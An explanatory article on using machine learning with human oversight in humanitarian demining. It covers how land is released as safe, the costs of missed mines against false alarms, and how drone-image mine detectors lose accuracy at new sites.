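# Human-in-the-loop AI for clearing landmines and explosive remnants: why experts stay responsible for decisions

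## How suspected land is declared safe, and where AI enters

Humanitarian demining means finding and removing landmines and other explosive ordnance after a conflict so that civilians can use the land again. Explosive ordnance means mines, cluster munitions, unexploded and abandoned munitions, booby traps and improvised devices. The charities, companies and state units that do this work are known in the field as demining organisations. A government body, the national authority, regulates them and accepts the land when they finish.

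Some of these organisations now use machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from labelled examples. It can search drone photographs for munitions, sort the signals from buried metal, or estimate which parts of a district are likely to hold mines. People still decide whether a piece of ground is dangerous or safe. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that the software's output has no effect until a person acts on it.

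Removing ordnance is a small part of the job by area. FSD (2026), a Swiss demining charity, reports that between June 2022 and September 2026 its teams in Ukraine surveyed about 134.3 million square metres and cleared 5.9 million, or roughly 23 square metres surveyed for each one cleared. Not all surveyed land is released, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much of the work is gathering evidence about land and deciding what to do with it.

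The process of declaring suspected land safe is called land release. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) set the international standard for it in *Land Release* (2009), which it has amended several times since. National authorities base their own rules on this standard.

### One field, from suspicion to signature

Suppose a four-hectare field lies outside a village in Sri Lanka. There was fighting nearby, nobody has planted most of it for years, and an old database entry marks the whole field as hazardous. *Land Release* (2024), by Sri Lanka's National Mine Action Centre, sets out who must do what next.

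The first step is a non-technical survey, which a team carries out without entering the suspected field. The team interviews villagers, former combatants and accident survivors, reads military maps and old clearance records, studies satellite images, and looks at the ground from a safe spot. Indirect evidence, such as fertile land lying unused or an accident that nobody can place exactly, makes the field a suspected hazardous area. Direct evidence, such as fragments or a crater that somebody has seen, a minefield record of proven reliability, or an animal that set off a mine at a known spot, makes it a confirmed hazardous area. Fear alone counts as neither kind of evidence. Under UNMAS rules, a team should not record land as suspected by default because it could not get there.

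Say the team sees fragments and an old warning sign along the northern edge. The northern hectare becomes a confirmed area, and the middle two stay suspected. The southern hectare is a vegetable plot that a family has worked for years without incident, so the team proposes to cancel it, which means removing it from the record without searching the soil. The national centre, which does the authority's work in Sri Lanka, must check and certify the report before the plot goes back to its users.

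For the two middle hectares, the authority issues a task order and the demining organisation writes a plan, which the authority must approve before work starts. Technical survey means investigating the ground itself, with detectors, machines, animals or remote sensors. It need not locate every item, only provide enough information to fix the boundaries, as Rabie and Basto (2026) explain in *Land Release Research Agenda*, written for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). If the deminers find explosive ordnance, the land becomes a confirmed area. If they find none, the organisation reports the land as reduced, and the authority decides whether to accept that.

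South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority, in its *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025), considers systematic technical survey ineffective there because so many of the mines are "nuisance" mines, scattered without a pattern. Its clearance teams instead start at the site of a known accident and work outwards.

The northern hectare needs clearance, which means removing or destroying all explosive ordnance down to a specified depth. This stage involves many very small decisions. Each time the metal detector gives a signal, the deminer has to work out what caused it. Sometimes a look, a brush or a magnet is enough, but otherwise the deminer has to dig.

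Someone also has to decide how far and how deep clearance should go. In South Sudan, teams searching for cluster munitions continue for at least 50 metres beyond the last item they find. For mines, the authority and the demining organisation agree on a distance for each task. The South Sudanese handover certificate has a depth of 13 centimetres preprinted on it.

Then come the checks, of which there are two sorts. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* distinguishes quality assurance, which builds confidence that a team will meet the requirements, from quality control, which builds confidence that it has met them. Accrediting an organisation before it starts is assurance. Inspecting the northern hectare afterwards is control, and in Sri Lanka it happens twice, once by the demining organisation and once by the national centre. (UNMAS is less insistent, and allows that a formal inspection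 after clearance may not always be justified.)

The final step is to sign over the land. In South Sudan, a representative of the demining organisation and any subcontractor sign the handover certificate. An official, usually the chief of operations, signs to accept the land on behalf of the authority and the UN mine action office that supports it. The responsible authority then signs for final receipt. The certificate is supported by a dossier containing the approved plan, the daily site diary, the detector test logs and a map on which the team must mark any patch it skipped. In Sri Lanka, the land returns to its owners through district and village officials, and the national centre may start checking how people use it three months later.

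So a person or an office is responsible for each of these decisions. They often base the decision on a report that somebody looked and found nothing.

### How much looking is enough

The standards require "all reasonable effort", which UNMAS defines as the minimum acceptable effort to find and record contaminated land, or to remove explosive ordnance and the suspicion of it. An organisation has met this requirement when committing more resources would be unreasonable in relation to the expected results.

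That is close to circular on its own, but the release criteria in the same standard are more useful. If a team found no evidence of contamination, it must have made enough effort that it could reasonably have been expected to find some if contamination had been present. If it did find evidence, it must have made enough effort that it could reasonably have been expected to find and remove all the contamination, within specified limits.

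Each national authority fills in the details, and what counts as enough varies with the land. One field may require a deminer with a detector and weeks of digging. For another, South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority accepts extensive cultivation over several seasons, with no sign of ordnance, as sufficient information for release. The required confidence is meant to be the same whether a team cancels, reduces or clears the land, but the definition attaches no number to it, which makes it hard to assess software against that standard.

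Residual risk is the risk that remains after all reasonable effort. It is never zero, and GICHD's advisory note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) lists the reasons. Survey teams work from incomplete information and sometimes overlook informants, such as women and children, who knew something. Ordnance turns up in places nobody had suspected. The equipment cannot detect some items, landslides move others, and people make mistakes. Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance* describes Algeria, for example, as dealing with previously unknown mined areas discovered after it had completed clearance.

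Clearance also covers land only to a specified depth, so a team that clears to 13 centimetres makes no claim about whether an aircraft bomb lies two metres down.

No organisation could meet a standard of zero risk, and Sri Lanka's National Mine Action Centre states that even full clearance cannot guarantee land completely free of explosive ordnance. According to UNMAS, when an organisation has followed the approved policy and the authority accepts the handover, that acceptance implies that the government considers the remaining risk tolerably low. Acceptance also affects who is liable if a mine is found later.

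### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Whether a search would have found the explosive ordnance present depends as much on the detectors as on the people. A miss is explosive ordnance that is present but that the method does not report. A false alarm is a report of explosive ordnance where there is none. Detection probability is the share of the ordnance present that a method reports under stated conditions.

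Metal detectors produce a lot of false alarms, because they respond to metal and most buried metal is rubbish. Rabie and Basto put the ratio at up to 100 false alarms for every real item. So take a strip of ground with ten mines and 1,000 bits of scrap in it, and suppose that the metal detector gives a signal over every one of them. Now add software that gives each signal a score between 0 and 1, higher when the signal looks more like the mines in its training examples. The threshold is the score above which the software reports a candidate, and the deminer digs only where there is a report. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

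| Threshold | Mines reported | Misses | False alarms | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dig at every signal) | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 150 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 30 | 70% |

The last three rows use the same software and differ only in the threshold, which a person chose. At a threshold of 0.5, the deminer avoids digging 850 unnecessary holes but leaves one mine in the ground.

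A score can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked it against known results. For example, 0.5 means an even chance of a mine only if about half the signals with that score are mines. Finding all ten mines, as in the row for 0.2, is weak evidence that a method rarely misses them. A method that misses one mine in ten on average, with each miss independent of the others, will still find all ten on a strip like this about 35 times in 100 (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

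A larger difficulty is that filling in the table requires knowing where the mines are, and on suspected land nobody knows. Testers therefore measure detection probability on ground where they know the mines' locations, and the result applies to a real field only as far as the field resembles the test site. A difference in soil alone can change the detection probability. Strongly magnetic soil can hide weak signals from deeper objects, and wet clay makes ground-penetrating radar less effective.

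### Where machine learning comes in

AI can first enter the process when people choose where to look. A model combines past conflict data, survey records and satellite imagery to give each patch of a district a risk score. The resulting map can help the national authority and survey teams decide which places to visit first, and perhaps where to draw the boundary of a hazardous area. Rabie and Basto ask how to build models of this kind that find and outline hazardous areas better than present practice does.

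During survey, AI is mainly used to detect objects in images. A drone photographs the field, software marks shapes that resemble known munitions, and an analyst reviews the marks. Part of the appeal is financial. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS, 2025) notes steep cuts in demining funds that year and argues that airborne sensing with deep-learning analysis could greatly accelerate land release in Africa. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, point to safety. Some newer fuzes can respond to proximity or a change in the magnetic field, so walking up to a device to identify it is itself dangerous. Hewitson and Timtchenko see the promise of drones and machine vision in detecting and characterising threats before anyone comes near, and not necessarily in removing devices faster than a human can.

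A mine that an analyst confirms in a photograph is about as direct as evidence gets, and it can change an area's status from suspected to confirmed hazardous. A photograph that shows no mines is much weaker evidence that the land is safe, because an ordinary camera cannot show what lies under soil or dense vegetation.

During clearance, the software uses the response from a metal detector or radar to estimate whether a buried object is ordnance or scrap, as in the table above. This use comes closest to the deminer's own decision, because a "scrap" label is only useful if someone is prepared not to dig.

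### What "autonomous" can mean

The word "autonomous" can describe three kinds of machine. The first moves by itself, such as a drone that flies a programmed grid without a pilot but does not assess the ground. The second reports by itself, such as software that works through thousands of photographs overnight and lists candidates with their coordinates. This is decision support, as long as a person treats the list as evidence and then makes and records the decision. The third releases land by itself, because an output of "no ordnance here" is enough, without human review, for a patch to count as cancelled, reduced or cleared.

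The dispute about expert responsibility concerns whether AI should decide that land is safe to release. A demining organisation could use autonomous drones and automated report writing on every task and still have a person make every release decision.

The definition of all reasonable effort does not require humans to do all the work, and dogs and ground-preparing machines already contribute. A national authority could in principle accept a software verdict as part of the effort, or even all of it for some types of land, if it had good reason to think the software would have found any mines or other explosives there. Authorities mostly lack good reason to think so at present. Rabie and Basto report that authorities have no commonly accepted protocols for testing remote-sensing tools, although the international standard on land release now covers them.

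In the field, supporting a decision and making it are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. If a deminer on the northern hectare passes over a signal because the software has labelled it scrap, nobody digs there. People still sign the certificate months later, and the software is officially only decision support, but its label determined that the spot was declared safe. The same thing happens when an analyst with 5,000 photographs opens only the 200 in which the software marked something. The other 4,800 are recorded as empty although no person has looked at them.

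## What a missed mine and a false alarm cost

Whether a deminer should act on a "scrap" label from software depends on how often such labels are wrong, and on how much worse it is to leave a mine than to dig up a nail.

### Who bears each error

A missed mine mainly endangers civilians. People can stay out of a field while signs mark it as dangerous, but once it is released as cleared, they plough it and let their children cross it. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, argued in *Counter-IED Report* in 2026 that rough clearance can therefore raise the risk, because a field with 80% of its contamination removed is more dangerous to a family than a field they never enter. His argument holds only where people stay out of suspected land. Cameron, Gibson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The value of statistical life and cost–benefit evaluations of landmine clearance*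 that farmers in Cambodia already cultivate some of it. For those farmers, removing 80% of the mines would be a clear gain.

Missed mines hurt deminers too. They caused about one in four manual clearance accidents in a database cited by GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas* (2005). They also cost money and damage reputations. If Croatian authorities learn of a mine on cleared land, they may list the area as suspected again and fine the company that cleared it, according to GICHD's *Residual Risk Management* (2020). Going back to a finished site roughly doubles the cost of logistics and support.

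After a false alarm, the deminer has to excavate the spot as if it held a mine. Rabie and Basto note that protective equipment works less well at such close range, and that most of the deminer deaths in an international accident register happened during excavation. They expect fewer excavations to make clearance safer as well as faster. The safety gain would have to come mostly from less fatigue, since a nail cannot explode and the deminer must still dig up the real mines. Most procedures require deminers to remove every piece of metal, and according to an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, hundreds of harmless objects per mine tire them and may lead to lost concentration, missed mines or casualties.

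Rabie and Basto's ratio of up to 100 false alarms for every real item can be higher in cluttered or mineralised soil, and the magazine article gives a range of 100 to 1,000 per mine. GICHD's guide to clearing improvised devices quotes Cambodian records from 1992 to 1998 in which 99.7% of detected items were scrap, or about 330 pieces for each item of ordnance. The base rate, meaning the share of signals that are ordnance, is therefore about 1% at a ratio of 100 to one and was about 0.3% in the Cambodian records.

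### When a signal can stay in the ground

Call the cost of investigating one signal D and the cost of a miss M, and let p be the chance that this particular signal is a mine. A deminer who digs spends D whatever turns up. A deminer who walks on spends nothing if the object is scrap but incurs M if it is a mine, which averages out at p × M. Walking on is cheaper only when p × M is less than D, which means when p is below

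p* = D / M

The rule is a special case of a result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that covers any choice between two actions with known costs. The general formula is p* = a / (a + b), where a is the cost of a needless dig and b is how much more it costs to leave a mine than to dig it up. Here a is D. Leaving a mine costs M but saves the dig, so b is M − D and p* = D / M.

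Digging up a mine can also set it off. If h is the average harm to the deminer from excavating a real mine, b shrinks by h and p* becomes D / (M − h). The change in p* is small unless excavating a mine is nearly as harmful, on average, as leaving it for a farmer to find.

Software follows this rule only if somebody builds it in. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. On ground where one signal in a hundred is a mine, a program that labels every signal as scrap is 99% accurate but misses every mine.

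### Ten thousand signals

Suppose a metal detector gives 10,000 signals and 100 of them are mines, in line with the ratio of 100 to one. Software then sorts the signals with a detection probability of 95%, and it wrongly reports 10% of the scrap as mines.

| Software's output | Mines | Scrap | Total | Share that are mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 95 | 990 | 1,085 | 8.8% |
| Dismissed | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 | 0.056% |

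Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dig costs $20 and a missed mine costs $2 million. Then p*, the probability of a mine above which digging is worth the cost, is 20 / 2,000,000, or one in 100,000. A dismissed signal has about a one in 1,800 chance of being a mine, which is about 56 times p*, so the deminers must still dig up every one. Digging them all up costs $178,300, while leaving them in the ground means missing five mines, at a cost of $10 million.

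The reason is easier to see in odds. If d is the detection probability and f is the share of scrap that the software wrongly reports, then after a dismissal

odds of a mine = odds beforehand × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here that is 1/99 × 0.05/0.90, or about 0.00056. A verdict of "nothing here" makes a mine 18 times less likely. To lower the chance of a mine from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the verdict would have to make one about 1,000 times less likely.

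Reducing false alarms does not help with this. If the software wrongly reported only 1% of the scrap, the chance that a dismissed signal was a mine would still be 0.051%. The software could change the answer only by missing fewer mines. With false alarms held at 10%, it would have to detect about 99.91% of mines, or miss roughly one in 1,100, and demonstrating that would take a test with thousands of mines.

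The software is still useful for deciding where to dig first. Digging at the signals it reports finds 95 mines for $21,700, or about $230 each, while digging at the ones it dismisses finds five more at $35,660 each.

All this assumes that the software gives only a yes or a no, which makes all dismissed signals look alike. If it gives scores, some dismissed signals will be much less likely to be mines than others, and in principle a team could leave only those uninvestigated. The scores would then have to be reliable for probabilities as low as one in 100,000. They also depend on how common mines were in the training examples. Suppose half of those examples were mines and the software gives a signal a score of 10%. On ground where 1% of signals are mines, Elkan's correction for the new base rate lowers that score to about 0.11%. The correction assumes that only the proportion of mines has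 changed, and that mines and scrap give the same signals as in training. A different soil or an unfamiliar mine breaks that assumption.

### How far the answer depends on the prices

The $20 estimate for a dig could be far off without changing the result. If a missed mine costs $2 million, not digging at a dismissed signal costs about $1,120 on average, so skipping the dig makes sense only if the dig costs more than that. GICHD's *Manual Mine Clearance Costings and Sensitivity Analysis* (2005) warns that reported clearance costs are often very incomplete, because they may leave out donated equipment, advisers and a share of headquarters expenses. Still, $20 is probably not too low. GICHD's *Operational Efficiency in Mine Action* (2023) puts the average cost of clearance at $10.65 per square metre in Lebanon, one of the most expensive countries it covers, and $0.37 in Cambodia. At Lebanon's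 average cost and the most common pace across all countries, 20 to 25 square metres per deminer per day, clearance costs about $240 per deminer per day, enough for twelve digs at $20 each.

The monetary value assigned to a miss matters much more. Economists have often valued a mine death at the victim's lost income, which in Cambodia came to about $2,000 over a lifetime. Cameron and colleagues instead asked Cambodian villagers in 2004 to choose between two imaginary communes. In one, a household had 1.46 million riels a year in cash and mines killed two people in 10,000 annually. In the other, the household had 200,000 riels more and mines killed four in 10,000. The interviewers adjusted the extra income until the villager found the two equally attractive. A villager indifferent at 200,000 riels would be accepting that sum for an added risk of two in 10,000, which implies a value of a billion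 riels, or about $260,000, per death. The survey's estimate was $400,000.

The table below applies several such values to the same 10,000 signals, assuming that each dig still costs $20 and each miss causes one death.

| Cost of a miss | Where the figure comes from | p* | Leave the dismissed signals? | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Lost income, Cambodia | 1% | Yes | 10% |
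| $25,000 | Lost income and leisure, Cambodia | 0.08% | Yes | 92.9% |
| $400,000 | Villagers' own choices | 0.005% | No | 99.55% |
| $1 million | Cost of a casualty in GICHD's 2005 model | 0.002% | No | 99.82% |
| $2 million | Illustration above | 0.001% | No | 99.91% |

The answer changes when the cost of a missed mine reaches $35,660, which is also the cost of finding each of the last five mines. The $2,000 figure in the top row would justify even software that reports 10% of the mines and 10% of the scrap, which is no better than picking signals at random. Digging up every signal costs $2,000 for each mine found, so at that figure full clearance only just breaks even. Anyone who accepts the figure therefore has an argument against clearing the field at all, with or without software.

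A missed mine does not always kill someone, because it may lie too deep or in a corner that nobody uses. If a death is valued at $400,000 and nothing else is counted, leaving the dismissed signals would cost less than digging them up as long as fewer than about 9% of missed mines killed someone. At $2 million per death, the figure is about 1.8%. Counting injuries, abandoned fields and the cost of returning to the site would lower both percentages. The break-even point also depends on the base rate. At Cambodia's 0.3%, the same software would leave one or two mines among nearly 9,000 dismissed signals, and digging up those signals would be worth the expense only if a missed mine cost more than about $120,000 on average, instead of $35,660.

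The $20 also leaves out the value of what the deminer could have done elsewhere. On an untouched field with the same base rate, each dig is 18 times as likely to uncover a mine as a dig at a dismissed signal. If deminers are scarce, that is a serious reason to send them to the untouched field instead. But people near that field may still be wary of it, while people on released land have stopped looking out for any mine left there.

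### The objection to pricing lives

Many people find it offensive to put a dollar figure on a death, and GICHD's 2005 study of risk suggests counting casualties instead where there is "cultural reluctance" to do so. The rule still works, because p* depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a dig, and Elkan says that costs need not be in money. One can instead ask how many fruitless digs are worth making to avoid leaving one mine in the ground. In the example, the dismissed signals hold one mine per 1,783 digs, so anyone willing to make that many should keep digging.

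Digging up the dismissed signals would take one deminer about 150 days at twelve digs a day. GICHD's efficiency study found that organisations spent fewer than 125 deminer days per mine in three-quarters of its cases, although the highest figure was almost three years of work by a whole team. By those standards, 150 days is a lot of work but not unprecedented.

A harder objection is about fairness, because a value taken from villagers' choices depends partly on how poor they are. Cameron and colleagues cite estimates from Bangkok of $1.3 million to $1.5 million for deaths from air pollution and traffic, several times their own figure for rural Cambodia. If each national authority used a local value, a detection probability of 99.7% could be high enough to justify leaving signals uninvestigated in a poor district but not in a rich one. That would violate a principle from safety regulation,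 mentioned in GICHD's 2005 study, that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. An authority could respect that principle by using the same value for a miss everywhere.

Another approach is to set a tolerable level of risk. Keeley proposes a limit common in other industries, one chance in a million per year. In Laos, which has just under eight million people, that would allow about eight casualties a year, compared with the 47 it had in 2023. This approach avoids putting a price on a life, but someone still has to choose the limit. Cost also remains part of the decision, because Keeley accepts that even a tolerable risk should be as low as is reasonably practicable. That test weighs further work against its cost, much as the "all reasonable effort" standard does.

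Few programmes make the trade-off explicit. GICHD (2025) describes assessments of residual risk as mostly qualitative and subjective, and says that cautious programmes end up clearing land where the risk is very low. It has asked for mathematical models to replace some of this judgement. Stating a value for M would at least let people see what they disagree about. In its guide to improvised devices, GICHD already expects organisations to specify in their accredited procedures when deminers may leave certain signals uninvestigated, and such a rule implies a value for M even if it is unwritten.

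### The same two errors on a map

Surveyors face these errors on a larger scale when they draw the outline of a hazardous area. If the outline is too narrow, nobody plans to search the ground outside it, so a single mistake can leave many mines undetected. If it is too wide, teams spend months searching clean ground that its owners could have been using. Rabie and Basto add that organisations without reliable evidence often resort to full clearance, sometimes of land that was already safe.

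In Keeley's experience, surveyors are so afraid of declaring mined land clear that they draw areas large enough to make the survey "largely meaningless". A surveyor who draws the area too small may be responsible for a death, whereas donors and landowners bear the consequences if it is too large. Contracts can add to the problem. GICHD's efficiency study observes that an organisation paid to clear a set number of square metres has little reason to ask whether all of them need clearing.

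The same study collected data from 10,121 task sites. Where clearance accounted for at least three-quarters of the land released, deminers found no explosive ordnance in 26% of tasks. In 2019, teams in Afghanistan cleared 30 areas of more than a square kilometre each without finding a mine. Part of the difficulty there is that anti-vehicle mines lie so far apart that deminers clear an average of 71,679 square metres for each one, compared with 2,702 for each anti-personnel mine.

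Clearing land that turns out to hold no mines is not necessarily a waste, and neither is digging up a nail. GICHD's 2005 study does, however, criticise the clearance of one site in Cambodia, which measured about 500 by 700 metres. In six months, 35 deminers had cleared 40% of the ground and found 30 mines, all in one straight line. Local information gave no sign of any others, and clearing the rest would take nine more months. The study calls this a poor use of resources and argues that the managers should have considered setting the land aside.

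That seems right, but it depends on how sure the managers could be that no mines were left. About 210,000 square metres remained, and Cameron and colleagues put the cost of clearance in Cambodia in those years at nearly a dollar per square metre, so finishing would have cost around $200,000. If a missed mine costs $2 million, stopping makes sense only when the chance of one more mine is below about one in ten. That threshold rises to about one in two if a missed mine costs $400,000.

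Keeley proposes a way to estimate such chances near the edge of a known minefield or cluster munition strike. Analysts would measure the distances between the items found, calculate their average and standard deviation (a measure of spread), and have the team search outwards for six standard deviations. If the distances follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the chance of an item lying farther out is well under one in a million, and about 4.9 standard deviations would be enough to reach one in a million. But a few hundred finds cannot show that the curve holds so far from the centre, where a single stray mine would matter most, and Keeley calls for an analysis of past clearance records to check this. The method also needs a dense pattern to measure, so it cannot be used where fighters laid one or two nuisance mines at a time.

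## Detecting surface mines in drone images

An ordinary colour camera on a drone seems to be the best available sensor for finding ordnance lying in the open. Baur's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025), compared 34 sets of sensor data and found that such a camera was the most accurate and cost-effective way to detect surface targets. However, the software that searches the photographs tends to perform much worse on ground unlike its training examples.

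### From flight plan to coordinates

Detection starts with the flight plan, because the drone's height determines how much ground each pixel covers. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 20 metres of ground when the drone flies at 10 metres, each pixel covers half a centimetre. The PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft and artillery scatter over wide areas, is about 12 centimetres across, so it spans 24 pixels. At 20 metres, each photograph covers four times as much ground, but the mine spans only 12 pixels. Binghamton University (2026), whose researchers work on this mine, recommends flying at 10 to 20 metres.

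The drone flies back and forth in parallel lines and takes overlapping photographs. Software finds points that appear in several photographs, works out where the camera was each time, and merges the photographs into one flat map. Markers with known coordinates are used to align the map with the ground. The merged images do not always line up exactly. In *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) merged 32 strips of imagery from a test field in Oklahoma where researchers had planted 143 inert munitions. GPS drift, the drone's movement and changing light left some markers distorted or doubled, but the munitions on the surface stayed visible and in the right place.

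The next step is the object detector, a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn a box around every mine they can see. For a new image, it produces a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "PFM-1", and a score between 0 and 1. The YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") predicts all the boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. Many detectors take images of only about 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking the whole photograph to that size would leave the PFM-1 about four pixels wide, so cutting the photograph into tiles is better.

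The software then removes boxes that score below a threshold and converts the rest into map coordinates for an analyst to check. The Binghamton team runs the detector on the original photographs rather than on a stitched map, which can blur fine detail. It calculates each position from the drone's location and the camera's angle. The average error was about 1.75 metres, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air*.

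### Precision, recall and average precision

A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires at least 50%.

Suppose a set of photographs shows five mines and the detector produces seven boxes. Here they are in order of score, with running totals:

| Score | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
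|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Mine | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.90 | Mine | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.75 | Stone | 2/3 = 67% | 40% |
| 0.60 | Mine | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.45 | Leaf | 3/5 = 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | Mine | 4/6 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.20 | Stone | 4/7 = 57% | 80% |

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the labelled mines that it reports. At a threshold of 0.5, the analyst sees four boxes, which mark three of the five labelled mines and one false alarm, so precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 80% but adds another false alarm. The detector doesn't box the fifth mine at any threshold.

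Average precision summarizes the whole list in one number. It is the precision at each row where a mine turns up, averaged over all the mines, with the missed mine counted as zero: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. When there are several classes of mine, researchers average this score across the classes and call the result mean average precision, or mAP.

Precision depends heavily on how common mines are in the test photographs. Suppose a detector marks 80% of the photographs that show a mine and 2% of those that don't. If 4,000 of 5,000 test photographs show a mine, it marks 3,200 correctly and 20 wrongly, for a precision of 99%. If only ten of 5,000 photographs of a real field show one, the same detector marks eight correctly and about 100 wrongly, for a precision of 7%.

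### What happens at a new site

Domain shift is a difference between the training data and field conditions, such as new soil, light, altitude or mine type, that lowers a detector's performance. Two 2026 studies measured its effect on mine detectors by testing them on images from elsewhere.

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detectors on images from Italy and tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. The full collection has 33,771 images, many of which show inert or replica PFM-1s or PMA-2s, another small anti-personnel mine. A ground robot took the images, not a drone, so the results apply only roughly to photographs taken from 10 or 20 metres up.

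The Binghamton study, *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin, 2026), used more than 5,800 photographs of an inert PFM-1 as a drone might see it, on bare ground, gravel, short grass and light snow around a university campus. The researchers trained one YOLO model on these photographs alone and another on the photographs plus COCO, a public collection of pictures of everyday objects. They then took new photographs of the inert mine and 3D-printed replicas in different places with different cameras. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the results for each model.

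| Study and detector | Recall, familiar data | Recall, new site | Precision, familiar data | Precision, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SULAND_v2: YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| SULAND_v2: YOLO26-Nano | 78.5% | 19.4% | 91.2% | 49.5% |
| SULAND_v2: D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| SULAND_v2: Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75.0% | 59.9% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| SULAND_v2: RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
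| Binghamton: YOLO, mine photographs only | 93% | 24% | 57% | 74% |
| Binghamton: YOLO, with everyday objects | 85% | 14% | 94% | 80% |

All 35 detectors in the SULAND_v2 study did worse on American images than on Italian ones, but some dropped much more than others. YOLOv12-Small had the highest mAP on the Italian test images, 0.908, but fell to 0.470 on the American ones. RF-DETR-Large, which builds on a network pretrained on a large set of unlabelled images, fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. Someone choosing a detector by its Italian score would have picked YOLOv12-Small, which missed 60% of the labelled mines in the American images, while another detector missed about a third.

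RF-DETR-Large processes 22 images a second, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small on the same hardware. The difference hardly matters when the photographs can be analysed after the flight. Even if 5,000 photographs were each cut into 48 tiles, RF-DETR-Large would get through them in about three hours.

D-FINE-XLarge is more worrying because almost 98% of its reports in the American images were right, yet it missed nearly two-thirds of the mines. An analyst who looked only at its reports would see hardly any mistakes and might well trust it. High precision is also easier to reach on the American images, because about 81% of them show a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images.

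Recall in the field could be better than these figures for two reasons. First, Lekhak and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to balance precision and recall on Italian images, and a lower threshold would find more mines. Second, recall here is measured per appearance in an image, whereas a drone usually photographs each mine several times. If three photographs gave independent chances of detection, a recall of 24% per image would become 56% per mine, and 67.5% would become 97%. The chances are not independent, though, because the same tuft of grass may cover the mine in all three photographs, and a detector that performs poorly on the local soil will do so in every photograph.

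Part of the apparent domain shift in the original SULAND collection came from a clerical error. The American labels had the numbers for the two mine types swapped, so a detector that correctly identified a PFM-1 was marked wrong. When Lekhak and colleagues swapped them back, the average mAP of five YOLOv8 models trained on the original labels rose from 10.1% to 35.0%, with no change to the models. They also found many unlabelled mines and empty bounding boxes, and relabelled the whole collection by hand. Training on the new labels raised the average mAP on Italian test images from 60.4% to 87.5%, but on American images only from 38.4% to 42.9%. Careful labelling clearly helped, but most of the gap between the two countries remained.

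The gap is harder to explain because the American images differ in terrain, vegetation, viewpoint, distance, and the size and colour of the mines all at once. The Binghamton researchers found that their software recognised the printed replicas slightly better than the inert mine, which has a Cyrillic letter cut into it to show that it is a training device. They suspect that the model relies partly on this letter, which live mines don't have, and on the exact shade of paint.

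Each study has only one new test set, and the two sets differ in difficulty, so the table cannot show that RF-DETR-Large would have beaten the Binghamton models on the Binghamton photographs. However, performance fell on the new test set in both studies. Lekhak and colleagues also cite earlier work by Baur's group on the PFM-1, where accuracy dropped from 99.3% on partly withheld test images to 71.5% on fully withheld ones.

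### Scores from a single field

Several of the best-known results include no figure for performance at a new site. Gallagher and Oughton (2025) published *AMLID*, a set of 12,078 images of 21 types of inert mine, all lying on the surface at one site in Kansas. They flew in January and May, at three times of day and at four heights, with a colour camera and a thermal camera side by side. They overlaid the thermal images on the colour images at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%, so the set contains 1,098 distinct scenes, each in eleven versions.

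Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, trained YOLO models on these images and reported an mAP of 86.8% for the best version, YOLOv11. Its scores by mine type were 70.3% for plastic anti-tank mines, 54.9% for metal anti-tank mines, 20.0% for plastic anti-personnel mines and 21.9% for metal anti-personnel mines. These four scores average 41.8%, and no average of them could exceed 70.3%, so the 86.8% must come from another way of averaging.

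The separate scores are the ones to use for anti-personnel mines, though they combine results from good and bad conditions. The YOLO models averaged 44.7% for plastic anti-personnel mines at a height of 5 metres and 7.1% at 20 metres.

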